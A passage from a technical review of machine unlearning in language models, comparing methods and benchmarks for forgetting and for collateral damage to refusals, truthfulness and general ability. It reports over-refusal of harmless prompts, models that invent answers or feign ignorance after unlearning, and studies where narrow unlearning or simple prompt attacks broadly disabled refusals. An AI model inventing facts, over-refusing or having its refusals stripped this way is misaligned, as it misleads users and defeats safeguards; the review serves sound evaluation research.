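Shi and colleagues argue that training can stay stable only if later updates avoid the shared directions or cancel earlier movement along them, which would produce the two failures. The theorem proves the growth but not this last step. Their evidence for it is that the measured share of each update along the main common direction fell towards zero as forgetting got worse. The theory also fits gradient ascent better than bounded losses, whose gradients shrink after forgetting.

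Shi and colleagues tested five methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, removing either a random 1% of the training data or one class at a time. With random removals, all five forgot less well as requests accumulated. Accuracy on the last forget set averaged about 33% higher than after a single request. With whole classes, two methods that train on random labels kept forgetting new classes fairly well but recovered old ones. One, SalUn, recovered most of the classes it had removed in roughly the 35th to 60th requests. Accuracy on the retained images mostly held up, so testing only retention would have missed the problem.

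The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-100, another image set. Two methods lost so much general accuracy under random removals that Shi and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, and some others forgot too little on the first request to show any decline. The claim that plasticity collapse is universal therefore goes beyond the results, and Shi and colleagues did not test language models. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, which used a substitute retain set, shows a hint of backward failure. After four rounds of requests, accuracy on the unlearned questions had risen to about 0.5 with most methods, while the paper's own method kept it near 0.4.

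### Separate adapters in MLUBench

Removal can do more damage in models that process images, because it can also disrupt the connection between vision and language. Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) test this in *MLUBench*, using 127 subjects (well-known people, films, buildings and others), 5,105 images and 15,414 question-and-answer pairs. They divide the subjects into four tasks and remove each task's subjects in turn.

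On LLaVA 7B, gradient ascent scored 0.38 for forgetting the first task right after its removal, and 0.01 after all four removals. NPO fell from 0.42 to 0.005 after only the second removal. GPT-4o graded the answers by how well they refused, so nonsense scored zero. Repeated unlearning often produced nonsense, so the drops do not mean that the knowledge came back. After the first removal, accuracy on retained subjects was only 0.12 for gradient ascent and 0.24 for NPO, which means that a single removal caused much of the damage.

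Their alternative, LUMoE, trains a separate low-rank adapter for each task to refuse questions about it. A second model classifies each query by subject and activates the matching adapter. Other queries go to the unchanged original model. Forgetting scores stayed between 0.95 and 1.00, and retained accuracy between 0.88 and 0.94. Keeping the changes separate made a large difference. When the same team trained the refusals into one model in sequence, accuracy on the first task's retained subjects fell from 0.51 to 0.27.

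An adapter took about 11 minutes to train and 170 MB to store, and matching a query to a task took about two seconds. Retained accuracy also depends on the router, falling on one task from 0.88 with the commercial model to 0.64 and 0.73 with two smaller open models.

### Filtering queries with CURaTE

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adds no adapters. Before deployment, it trains a small model that turns sentences into vectors. The training data contains pairs of questions with the same meaning, which should have similar vectors, and pairs with similar wording but different meanings, which should not. This training requires neither the forget set nor the retain set.

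Each deletion request then adds one vector to a database. CURaTE compares the vector of each user question with those in the database and refuses to answer if the similarity of the closest match exceeds a threshold. Handling a round of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with three to five and a half minutes for the methods that trained the language model or an adapter. The check added 0.01 seconds to each query.

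After three rounds on TOFU, the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.509 to 0.043 for forgotten authors, even with reworded questions. For retained authors it fell only from 0.973 to 0.961, while NPO with a retain set reduced it to 0.815. Answers about real authors and world facts did not change.

Filtering also causes collateral damage by refusing harmless questions. On TruthfulQA, the score on harmless questions that resembled the forbidden ones fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Across four benchmarks, the detector caught about 93% of forbidden questions, and about 90% of its refusals were correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more forbidden questions but refuse more harmless ones. Bae and colleagues tested at most ten rounds and did not fully test attempts to evade the filter, such as asking for a forbidden fact indirectly.

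More fundamentally, the knowledge is still in the weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the filter, so this approach doesn't protect open-weight models. It also fails the retraining goal completely, and the database adds a new record of what people wanted removed. A company that serves a model only through its own website may find these drawbacks acceptable if its goal is suppression. It could also apply the filter as soon as each removal request arrives and remove the knowledge from the weights later, in batches, which would require fewer updates.

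## Checking safety-relevant skills

Studies that remove hazardous knowledge, such as *ICCU* (2026) and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), often measure collateral damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU can show whether a model still recognises correct answers, but not what the model writes when somebody asks for help with a crime, or whether it still gives sensible answers about infectious disease.

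Five skills deserve separate tests:

- Refusing harmful requests, while still answering harmless questions that use similar words.
- Truthfulness, which includes admitting ignorance about the removed subject.
- Avoiding bias, meaning that answers don't rely on stereotypes about social groups.
- Protecting privacy, by not disclosing personal information about anyone.
- Harmless expert knowledge, such as the biology that doctors need and the computer security that defenders need.

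Unlearning can damage safety-relevant skills in three ways. A model may stop refusing harmful requests, give empty or garbled answers on sensitive subjects, or lose knowledge that people use for defence, such as how to recognise an infection or repair a vulnerable server. A test that counts only harmful answers detects lost refusals but scores garbled text as a success.

### Lost refusals

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that reducing a model's refusals in one domain can also reduce them in others. The researchers used a bounded unlearning loss to make two chat models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, less likely to refuse requests in one domain, then measured refusals in seven domains. The main runs used no retain data, although the researchers chose when to stop by checking that the MMLU score had fallen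 by less than 3%.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused. "Safety" is the study's name for a broad category of dangerous requests. The last row covers harmless prompts, where a lower number is better.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Qwen, original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
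| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |

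Removing cybersecurity refusals had limited side effects, apart from a 30-point fall in safety refusals on Mistral. Removing safety refusals affected every domain on both models. On Mistral, cybersecurity and bias refusals each fell by 57 points, as much as the safety refusals being targeted. MMLU fell by only 1.1 points on Mistral and 0.2 on Qwen. The stopping rule guaranteed that any fall in MMLU would be small, but the result still shows that someone who monitors only MMLU can miss a collapse in refusals.

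Qwen also began answering most of the harmless prompts it used to refuse. Its tendency to refuse had weakened in general, not just on particular subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning to make the models comply in one domain had similar side effects, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning losses.

The prompts for the bias scores came from BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, but Mushtaq and colleagues recorded whether the model refused to answer, not whether its answers were biased. The fall from 96.5% to 39.5% therefore shows that the model refused less often. Because a model can answer these questions fairly, finding out whether bias increased would require examining the answers.

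To explain the pattern, Mushtaq and colleagues computed a concept vector for each of the two target domains. They ran 200 prompts from the domain through the original model, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and found the main direction along which these activations varied. They then measured how closely prompts from other domains aligned with that direction at the fifth layer, because earlier research suggested that refusal behavior begins to emerge around there. On Mistral, the cybersecurity vector aligned most closely with safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with every other domain. These overlaps roughly matched the domains where refusals occurred.

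This account is plausible but incomplete. It rests on two target domains and one layer, and it doesn't explain why toxicity refusals on Mistral fell by only 3.5 points even though the safety vector overlapped with that domain too. Mushtaq and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusals across many subjects. If refusals depend on a shared mechanism like this, unlearning one domain could damage refusals in another, even if the two have little in common.

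Adding retain data restored some of the losses. The retain set contained equal proportions of refusals from the other domains, along with harmless instructions from Alpaca. After safety refusals were removed from Mistral, adding this data raised its cybersecurity refusal rate from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above the original level, but its bias refusal rate only from 39.5% to 56.5%. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered from 13% to 55% and bias refusals from 62% to 70%, while privacy refusals did not recover. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the recovery as large if not always complete, which is fair for cybersecurity but overstates the recovery for bias.

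The experiment shows that refusals in different domains can decrease together, but it is only indirect evidence about removing knowledge because it removed a behaviour. Its forget set consisted of refusals, so every update pushed directly against refusing. A forget set of virology papers contains no refusals, so an update that removes virology may not affect the model's refusals.

### Removing knowledge with RMU

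*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It has 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The requests are based on substances and hazards that laws or international standards regulate. The main measure is the violation rate, the percentage of requests to which a model gives a disallowed answer, as judged by GPT-5.

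They tested two chat models before and after RMU, with its usual retain set, had removed hazardous knowledge, including biology and chemistry.

| Subject | Zephyr 7B, original | After RMU | Mixtral 8x7B, original | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0 | 87.0 | 79.2 | 57.2 |
| Chemistry | 75.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Medicine | 91.0 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Pharmacology | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
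| Physics | 91.4 | 92.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Psychology | 93.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| All subjects | 90.3 | 89.6 | 80.6 | 77.5 |

The violation rate fell substantially only in biology, and mostly on Mixtral. The rate for chemistry hardly changed, although Jiang and colleagues list it among the removed subjects. MMLU scores fell by about one point on both models.

If RMU had damaged refusals in general, violations should have risen in the other subjects. The largest rise was three points, for physics on Mixtral. With 500 prompts per subject, that is about 1.2 standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples, so chance could easily explain it. This is some evidence that removing knowledge with a retain set needn't weaken refusals in other subjects.

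However, both models refused few of the requests even before unlearning, so their refusal rates could not fall much. Zephyr gave disallowed answers to 90% of the requests, and Mixtral to 81%. A stronger test would start with a model that refuses most of them.

The fall in biology is also ambiguous, because Mixtral may have refused more often, lacked the knowledge to answer, or produced nonsense. The instructions for the GPT-5 judge list only two kinds of acceptable reply, a plain refusal and a refusal with safe advice, and have no category for garbled text.

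Jiang and colleagues tried to determine whether safe replies from five other models reflected ignorance or refusal. They asked each model whether it could answer harmless questions about the scientific term in a harmful request. If it answered yes, they attributed its safe reply to alignment. Most safe replies met this criterion. The method would be less reliable after unlearning, because a damaged model may give wrong answers about its own knowledge.

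Unlearning can also improve safety, depending on what the forget set contains. *DualOptim+* (2026) treats safety training as unlearning, with unsafe responses as the forget set and 20,000 Alpaca instructions as retain data. All the unlearning methods it tested raised the safety score, but the unlearned models also refused 28% to 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous.

### Empty, garbled and invented answers

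Low violation rates can come from a model that no longer writes anything useful. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Dialectics of Alignment* when they compared their safety method with gradient ascent. They used gradient ascent to train Mistral 7B to forget 9,000 unsafe examples, with a KL penalty on 5,800 retain examples to preserve its other outputs. The model stayed coherent on harmless prompts but degenerated on unsafe topics, for instance by repeatedly printing the heading for an answer with nothing beneath it.

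The KL penalty apparently protected the model's behavior on the kinds of prompt in the retain set, but not on sensitive subjects. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that destructive unlearning shatters the model's internal representations of those subjects. This goes beyond their evidence, which describes only one model's outputs from one run of a baseline. The model was also a base model that hardly ever refused, so the experiment can't show whether refusals would have survived.

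The main experiments by Hashemzadeh and colleagues show why a safety score should be paired with a usefulness score. A judge first decided whether each answer was safe, then rated the safe ones for usefulness from 1 to 10, where about 5 is neutral. A version of the model trained only on refusals was safe on 98% to 100% of prompts in four harm categories but scored about 5 for usefulness. Someone asking about self-harm may need information or encouragement to seek help, and Hashemzadeh and colleagues warn that a blanket refusal could send that person to a less careful service.

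An invented answer can be worse than a meaningless one because the reader may believe it. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its cardiovascular risks. After unlearning, a model trained with RMU made up a description of the drug, while one trained with NPO repeated meaningless words. They tested nine methods on WMDP in the usual setup with a retain loss, and none met all their standards for honesty.

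One method that trains a model to say "I don't know" produced frequent refusals, but the model still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, so it had kept some of the knowledge. In other cases, the model refused at first but answered when the user asked again. Gu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of questions the model refuses the first time by the share of those it still refuses when asked again. A model that refuses 80 of 100 questions and then answers half of those 80 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

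When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option in multiple-choice tests, models damaged by gradient ascent chose it often, which looked like honesty. A control test replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, to check whether the models had understood the option or merely preferred its place in the list. Shuffling the options brought the choices down towards chance, so much of the apparent honesty came from position.

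A model can score higher on standard unlearning metrics while producing more garbled text. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) added a loss term that pushes the internal representations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. They combined it with SimNPO and tested it on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. At the term's default strength of 1, the overall unlearning score rose from 0.688 to 0.785, but a classifier's average confidence that answers about forgotten authors were clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59. At a strength of 0.3, the score was still 0.766 and the text was slightly cleaner than without the term.

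None of these models refused any of the 400 forget questions, judging by a search for common refusal phrases. This isn't surprising, since their training never taught them to refuse. Gu and colleagues show that further training can help. Their method, ReVa, takes a model already unlearned with RMU and shifts its internal representations of forget questions towards those that normally accompany a refusal. Its rate of refusals that held up after a follow-up was almost twice that of the second-best method, and it also improved honesty on retained material.

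### Truthfulness and instruction following

Tang and Khanna also used 13 measures of general ability and alignment. TruthfulQA accuracy was 43.9% with SimNPO and 44.9% with their extra term. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, the strict scores for whole prompts were 48.2% and 48.6%, respectively. Every difference for which they could calculate a standard error was at most 1.2 standard errors.

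This is the best available evidence that these skills can stay stable, but it is weaker than it looks because both models had already been through unlearning and neither was compared with the original. The comparison shows that the extra term did no measurable harm, but SimNPO could already have lowered both scores. Both versions also used retain data, and the unlearning target was a set of invented authors, which has little to do with safety.

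The test was also too small to rule out moderate losses. Given the standard errors, it could easily miss a fall of four points on TruthfulQA or six on IFEval. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions in general, so it wouldn't detect a model that invents facts only about the subject it was supposed to forget, as the RMU model did with Vioxx.

### Lost defensive knowledge

Defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A programmer fixing a vulnerability has to understand how an attack on it works, and a doctor treating an infection has to know how it spreads. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey existing methods and conclude that they can isolate the target knowledge only approximately.

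The benchmarks themselves mix the two. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters examined 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. This changes what counts as a good score. Suppose unlearning reduces a model to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions but leaves it as accurate as before on the 20 harmless ones. For Gemma 2 9B, which originally scored 58%, the result would be

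$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The harmless questions tend to be basic, so the model could know the answers to all of them. If it did, the ideal score would be 37%. A score of 25%, which researchers usually treat as perfect forgetting, would then mean that the model had also lost harmless security knowledge.

The same calculation for Zephyr 7B, which starts at 44%, gives an ideal score of at least 28%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RMU scored 26.9% and CALIBURN scored 28.7%. Both are too close to 28% to show whether the harmless knowledge survived, especially since the estimate depends on 20 questions. Researchers could find out by labelling the harmless questions and scoring them separately.

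Accuracy on such questions would still measure only part of the skill. Defenders ask a model to explain a warning, review code or suggest a repair. A model could recognise the right option but give a garbled explanation. None of the studies here measured performance on these tasks before and after unlearning.

### Why safety skills might be fragile

Models learn to refuse mostly during post-training, which uses far less data than pre-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that skills learned in post-training are fragile, but they measured mathematics and instruction following, not refusals.

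Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that refusals are easy to disrupt. On a 300-prompt version of their benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick's violation rate rose from 28% to at least 80% under each of three simple prompt attacks, which left the weights unchanged. If rewording a prompt can stop a model from refusing, a small change to its weights may do so too. But nobody tested whether general knowledge is equally easy to disrupt, so this doesn't show that refusals are more fragile than general knowledge.

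They also found that BioMistral, a model specialised for biology and medicine, gave disallowed answers to 91.5% of requests. They suggest that further training on scientific text can erode refusals, which would also matter for unlearning on scientific text. But they did not test the model before its specialisation, and it may have refused very little to begin with.

The RMU results count against a simple version of this explanation. If late training made refusals fragile under any update, violations on Mixtral should have risen across subjects, but they barely changed. RMU's retain loss and the small number of layers it alters may have protected the refusals. A forget-only method that affects the whole model more strongly might not protect them.

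Closeness to the forget topic better explains other kinds of damage. Hashemzadeh and colleagues' model broke down on unsafe topics but not on harmless prompts. Su and colleagues found that perplexity rose more on passages from the same subject area as the forget set.

The evidence is mixed on whether closeness to the forget set predicts which refusals will fall. The concept vectors correctly suggest that removing safety refusals would have wider effects than removing cybersecurity refusals. But on Mistral, refusals in the bias domain fell as much as in any other, though bias has no obvious connection with most dangerous requests. Testing only the domains that seem related to the forget set would have missed that drop.

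### Checks for each skill

These checks don't require the missing retain set, because most of the prompts are public. Each should compare the unlearned model with the original.

| Skill | What to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Harmful requests in several domains, including ones far from the forget topic | Refusals, and how many survive a follow-up question |
| Answering harmless requests | XSTest, and ordinary questions that use words from the forget set | Refusals and garbled answers |
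| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, and open questions about the removed subject | True answers, admissions of ignorance and inventions |
| Avoiding bias | BBQ | Stereotyped answers, separately from refusals |
| Protecting privacy | Requests for personal details, including those of people outside the forget set | Disclosures and refusals |
| Harmless expert knowledge | Harmless questions next to the target, and practical defensive tasks | Accuracy, and whether reliable sources support the explanation |

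A model that refuses to reveal personal information may still retain it. Shankar and colleagues recommend considering attackers who use membership inference, which tests whether a model saw a particular record in training. They note that models memorise personal data most often when it is rare or repeated, so the test prompts should cover both kinds.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists testing on held-out data as one way to verify that a model has lost dangerous knowledge. Held-out questions about closely related harmless topics would show what else the model lost.

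Before unlearning, measuring how often the original model refuses is useful, because a model that already answers 90% of harmful requests has few refusals to lose. Chat models also need to be tested in their usual conversation format. Hashemzadeh and colleagues sent plain prompts, which suits a base model but could make a chat model refuse less often than it does in normal use.

Evaluators should then classify each reply as a refusal, a useful safe answer, a harmful answer, an invented answer or garbled text. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is an unreliable way to do this. When Jiang and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels of safe and unsafe replies, phrase matching was right 64% of the time, while GPT-5 and LlamaGuard, a free safety classifier, were each right 85% of the time. Even these better judges were wrong about one reply in seven, so a person should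 read a sample of the replies, especially those on the forget topic. The test also needs enough prompts to detect the smallest loss that would matter.

Mushtaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and current models at the first word of the reply, where a refusal often begins. On Qwen, this divergence grew in domains outside the target as training continued. During training, tracking it on a few hundred harmful prompts could warn of spreading damage before the model has to write full answers, which take more compute. A rise would still need checking, because improvements also increase KL divergence.

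If refusals fall, the developer can add generated refusals from every affected domain to the replay text and train again. The training and the final test should use different prompts, and the developer should also repeat the test on harmless requests. In Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment on Qwen, adding refusals and ordinary instructions raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10.5% to 18%, and 45% of harmful cybersecurity requests still got through.

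## Testing whether general capability survived

After removing virology from a model, a developer also needs to check whether it can still write a program, summarise a contract or work out a discount. Most unlearning studies test this with MMLU or a benchmark's own utility score. Those scores drop sharply when a model collapses, but they may not drop when it loses a narrower ability. Zhu and colleagues' Mistral model, for example, lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics while its MMLU score stayed level.

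Benchmarks also define utility differently. Ren and colleagues warn that a benchmark's own score may not match a model's performance in real use, and argue that developers should rerun their usual pre-release internal tests. This is sensible, but internal tests have the same weaknesses if they rely mostly on multiple-choice questions and average scores.

### Similar exam scores, different models

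McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE, their Gauss–Newton method, with ELM and RMU on Zephyr-7B. The three unlearned models scored within 0.6 points of each other on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, so they had forgotten similar amounts on these topics. Besides MMLU, the researchers used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks written answers out of ten, and the KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 Alpaca instructions. To measure the divergence, they had the original model reply to each instruction, then compared the original and unlearned models' predictions at every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply.

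| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL per token (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 (0.063–0.069) |
| RMU | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 (0.044–0.061) |
| K-FADE | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 (0.024–0.035) |

Each MMLU score has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the test can barely separate the three methods. The gap between ELM and RMU is about 1.4 standard errors. KL separates the methods clearly, with ELM and K-FADE differing by more than a factor of two.

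The small per-token KL values add up over a reply. For 100 tokens at the average rate, they total 6.7 for ELM, 5.3 for RMU and 2.9 for K-FADE. A reply of that length from the original model is therefore typically about 1/800 as likely under the ELM model as under the original, about 1/200 as likely under RMU and about 1/18 as likely under K-FADE.

The average doesn't show how the change is spread across replies. ELM altered nearly every reply a little, whereas RMU left most replies almost alone and changed a few drastically. K-FADE had a similar group of drastically changed replies, but changed the rest less than RMU did. McKinney and colleagues read the replies that diverged most and found that RMU and K-FADE produced gibberish on text about viruses, hacking or computer security. K-FADE's failures centred on cell biology, virology and genetics more than on specific diseases. Some of this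 suppression is intended, but a biology student would count the loss of genetics as damage.

ELM failed at a different task, programming. It responded to simple C programs with irrelevant text, although its MMLU and MT-Bench scores did not indicate a problem with programming. After removing knowledge of biology and hacking, an evaluator would have little reason to test for this failure, except perhaps that hacking involves code. McKinney and colleagues give no pass rate for programming, so the size of the loss is unknown.

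KL has two limitations as a test. It favours methods that minimise KL, as K-FADE does on its retain data, though K-FADE never used the Alpaca instructions. It is also measured on text that the original model wrote, so it misses what happens when an unlearned model writes its own reply, where it may choose a bad word early on and continue from it.

### Why multiple choice can hide lost fluency

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model because researchers usually score them by comparing only the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers and taking the largest as its choice. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.20, C 0.15 and D 0.10, while a damaged model gives each letter a thousandth of that and puts the remaining 99.9% on a meaningless fragment. Both models choose A, but the damaged one would almost certainly print the fragment if asked to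 write an answer.

Small errors also accumulate when a model writes text, but not when it takes an exam scored on a single prediction per question. If each word has a 1% chance of being nonsensical, a 200-word reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one nonsensical word.

In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) show how large the gap can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older and weaker language model, on a Harry Potter novel, then removed sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron in turn. The table compares gradient ascent plus a KL retain loss with their own method, which penalises only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and they measured perplexity on WikiText.

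| Characters removed | Ascent with KL: ARC-Easy | Ascent with KL: perplexity | Forgetting-MarI: ARC-Easy | Forgetting-MarI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 33.7 | 46.1 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 44.6 | 34 billion | 44.0 | 38.5 |

After the third removal, gradient ascent was still slightly ahead on ARC-Easy, even though its perplexity was almost a billion times higher. Guessing scores about 25% on this test, so the model could still rank answers fairly well for its size.

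However, perplexity can exaggerate damage. It is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a minority of words to which the model now assigns almost no probability can dominate it. If a fifth of the words each had a log-probability of −100 and the rest were unaffected, perplexity would be in the billions. A very high perplexity therefore shows that the model's predictions are badly wrong, but someone has to read the model's output to find out what is wrong with it.

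GPT-2 scored 25% on MMLU after pure gradient ascent was used to remove a tenth of the novel's sentences at once. That was higher than the original model (23%), the model retrained without those sentences (24%) and every other method. But its perplexity was about 2 × 10⁴³, compared with 23 for the original. Xu and colleagues conclude that good benchmark scores don't guarantee useful ability, and recommend measuring perplexity as well.

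Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, which helps explain the result. GPT-2 Large could do no better than guess before unlearning, so it had no ability on this test for unlearning to remove. A model that always chooses the same letter scores the percentage of questions with that answer, so a change in which letter the model favors could easily move the score by two points.

Other multiple-choice tests did show the collapse. ARC-Easy fell from 46% to 24%. PIQA, which tests practical common sense with two options per question, fell from 66% to 53%, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, fell from 36% to 25%. All three ended near the level of guessing. In the same study, MMLU did show the damage to Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 30% after fine-tuning and 23% after gradient ascent, the lowest score of any method.

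This supports the usual defence of standard benchmarks, that they take little compute and catch the failures that would make a model useless. MMLU also detected the collapse of Zephyr-7B under gradient ascent and FLAT. It is a reasonable first screen for any model that scores well above chance before unlearning. A large drop in the score is strong evidence of damage, but a stable score is only weak evidence that the model can still write, program or do arithmetic.

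### How a composite can rise while one part falls

TOFU's utility combines scores for retained authors, real authors and world facts with a harmonic mean. For n scores, this is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = \frac{H^2}{n\, x_i^2}$$

The second expression gives the effect of a small change in one score. The effect depends on the inverse square of that score, so a change counts about five times as much when the score is 0.4 as when it is 0.9.

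Suppose a model scores 0.90 on retained authors, 0.40 on real authors and 0.40 on world facts. Unlearning lowers the first score to 0.60 and raises the other two to 0.55.

| | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| After | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The composite improves even though the model has lost a third of its score on the knowledge the retain set represents. This is how SHRED's utility could rise slightly despite a considerable loss on retained authors.

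Such gains are more likely on TOFU because, as Ren and colleagues point out, the initial fine-tuning overfits the model and lowers its scores on the real questions. Testing the model before fine-tuning too would show how much of a gain is just the model regaining what it lost in fine-tuning.

The harmonic mean keeps good scores on some abilities from masking the complete loss of another. If two scores are 0.90 and the third falls to 0.01, the ordinary mean is still 0.60, while the harmonic mean is 0.03. However, the harmonic mean does little to reveal a moderate drop in a score that started high.

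A composite score is even harder to interpret when it includes a measure of forgetting. Tang and Khanna combine forgetting and utility in a single score, again with a harmonic mean. When they added their extra loss term to Gradient Difference on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall score rose from 0.665 to 0.722. Utility rose from 0.539 to 0.674, but the forgetting score fell from 0.868 to 0.778. Someone choosing a method by the overall score would not notice that the model forgot less with the extra term.

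### Questions near the boundary

General benchmarks contain few questions close to the removed knowledge, where damage is most likely. Peleg, Singh and colleagues released SUITE in July 2026 to test this nearby knowledge (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*). It covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

SUITE defines 25 facts to forget for each topic and tests them with three types of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, and an indirect question requires some reasoning to connect the two. A fact counts as forgotten only if no rewording of any question reveals it.

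The questions about what to keep fall into four groups, illustrated here for the Challenger disaster:

- Questions on related subjects, in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness. The nearest tier includes the year of the shuttle's first flight, and more distant ones cover other space missions and other accidents.
- Questions with the same sentence form, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
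- Questions that share a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.
- General knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The second group is included because forget losses also act on ordinary phrases like "how many seconds after". Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept more utility when the retain set contained sentences with the same structure as the forget set. The third group tests whether the model has only learned to react to a word.

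Peleg and colleagues first trained several methods on a narrower dataset modelled on Singh and colleagues' history questions, then tested the models on all of SUITE. The narrower dataset had only direct questions to forget and related subjects to keep. PDU treats retention as a constraint on the optimisation, and JensUn++ is the team's extension of JensUn. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly. The last column shows the percentage of target facts that the model revealed in response to at least one question.

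| Method | General knowledge | Same sentence form | Shared word | Nearest subject | Facts still revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 100 |
| Gradient Difference | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 16 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 96 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 92 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 100 |
| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 4 |

Every method except Gradient Difference kept general knowledge within two points of the original but lost at least 28 points of accuracy on the nearest subject. RMU did especially badly at the boundary. Direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but adding reverse and indirect questions recovered all of them. RMU also reacted to "Challenger" but not to "challenger". Its good scores on more distant subjects therefore came with very little forgetting. A comparison at matched forgetting would have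 missed this if it had measured forgetting with direct questions alone.

SUITE's own training data marks the boundary between what to forget and what to keep more precisely, and its questions are separate from those in the test. With this data, the average score on everything to be kept rose from 23.8% to 45.2% for Gradient Difference and from 39.5% to 46.8% for PDU, compared with 51.1% for the original model. NPO's score fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%, but it forgot far more than before. Someone doing forget-only unlearning could generate the same kinds of questions and use them as replay prompts, provided that the test used different ones.

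Another experiment shows how misleading MMLU can be about this kind of damage. Peleg and colleagues used SUITE's training data to remove all four topics in turn from Ministral 3 3B.

| Method | MMLU | Everything to be kept | Nearest subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| PDU | 67.0 | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| NPO | 66.0 | 41.4 | 25.3 |
| Gradient Difference | 65.6 | 39.9 | 12.0 |
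| JensUn++ | 64.5 | 50.1 | 29.3 |
| JensUn | 64.1 | 47.9 | 24.0 |

The three methods that raised MMLU scores lost 11 to 13 points on the knowledge they were meant to keep, while the two that lowered MMLU scores lost only three to five. The MMLU changes are probably noise. The test used 2,000 questions, so a difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The pattern also did not hold on Llama 3.2 3B, where PDU gained half a point on MMLU and lost only 1.4 points on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

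On Llama too, written answers got worse after NPO although the MMLU score barely changed, from 58.0% to 58.2%. The model's replies to general requests were more repetitive, and an AI judge that compared 100 replies with the original model's gave it a score of 37.5, where 50 means equal quality.

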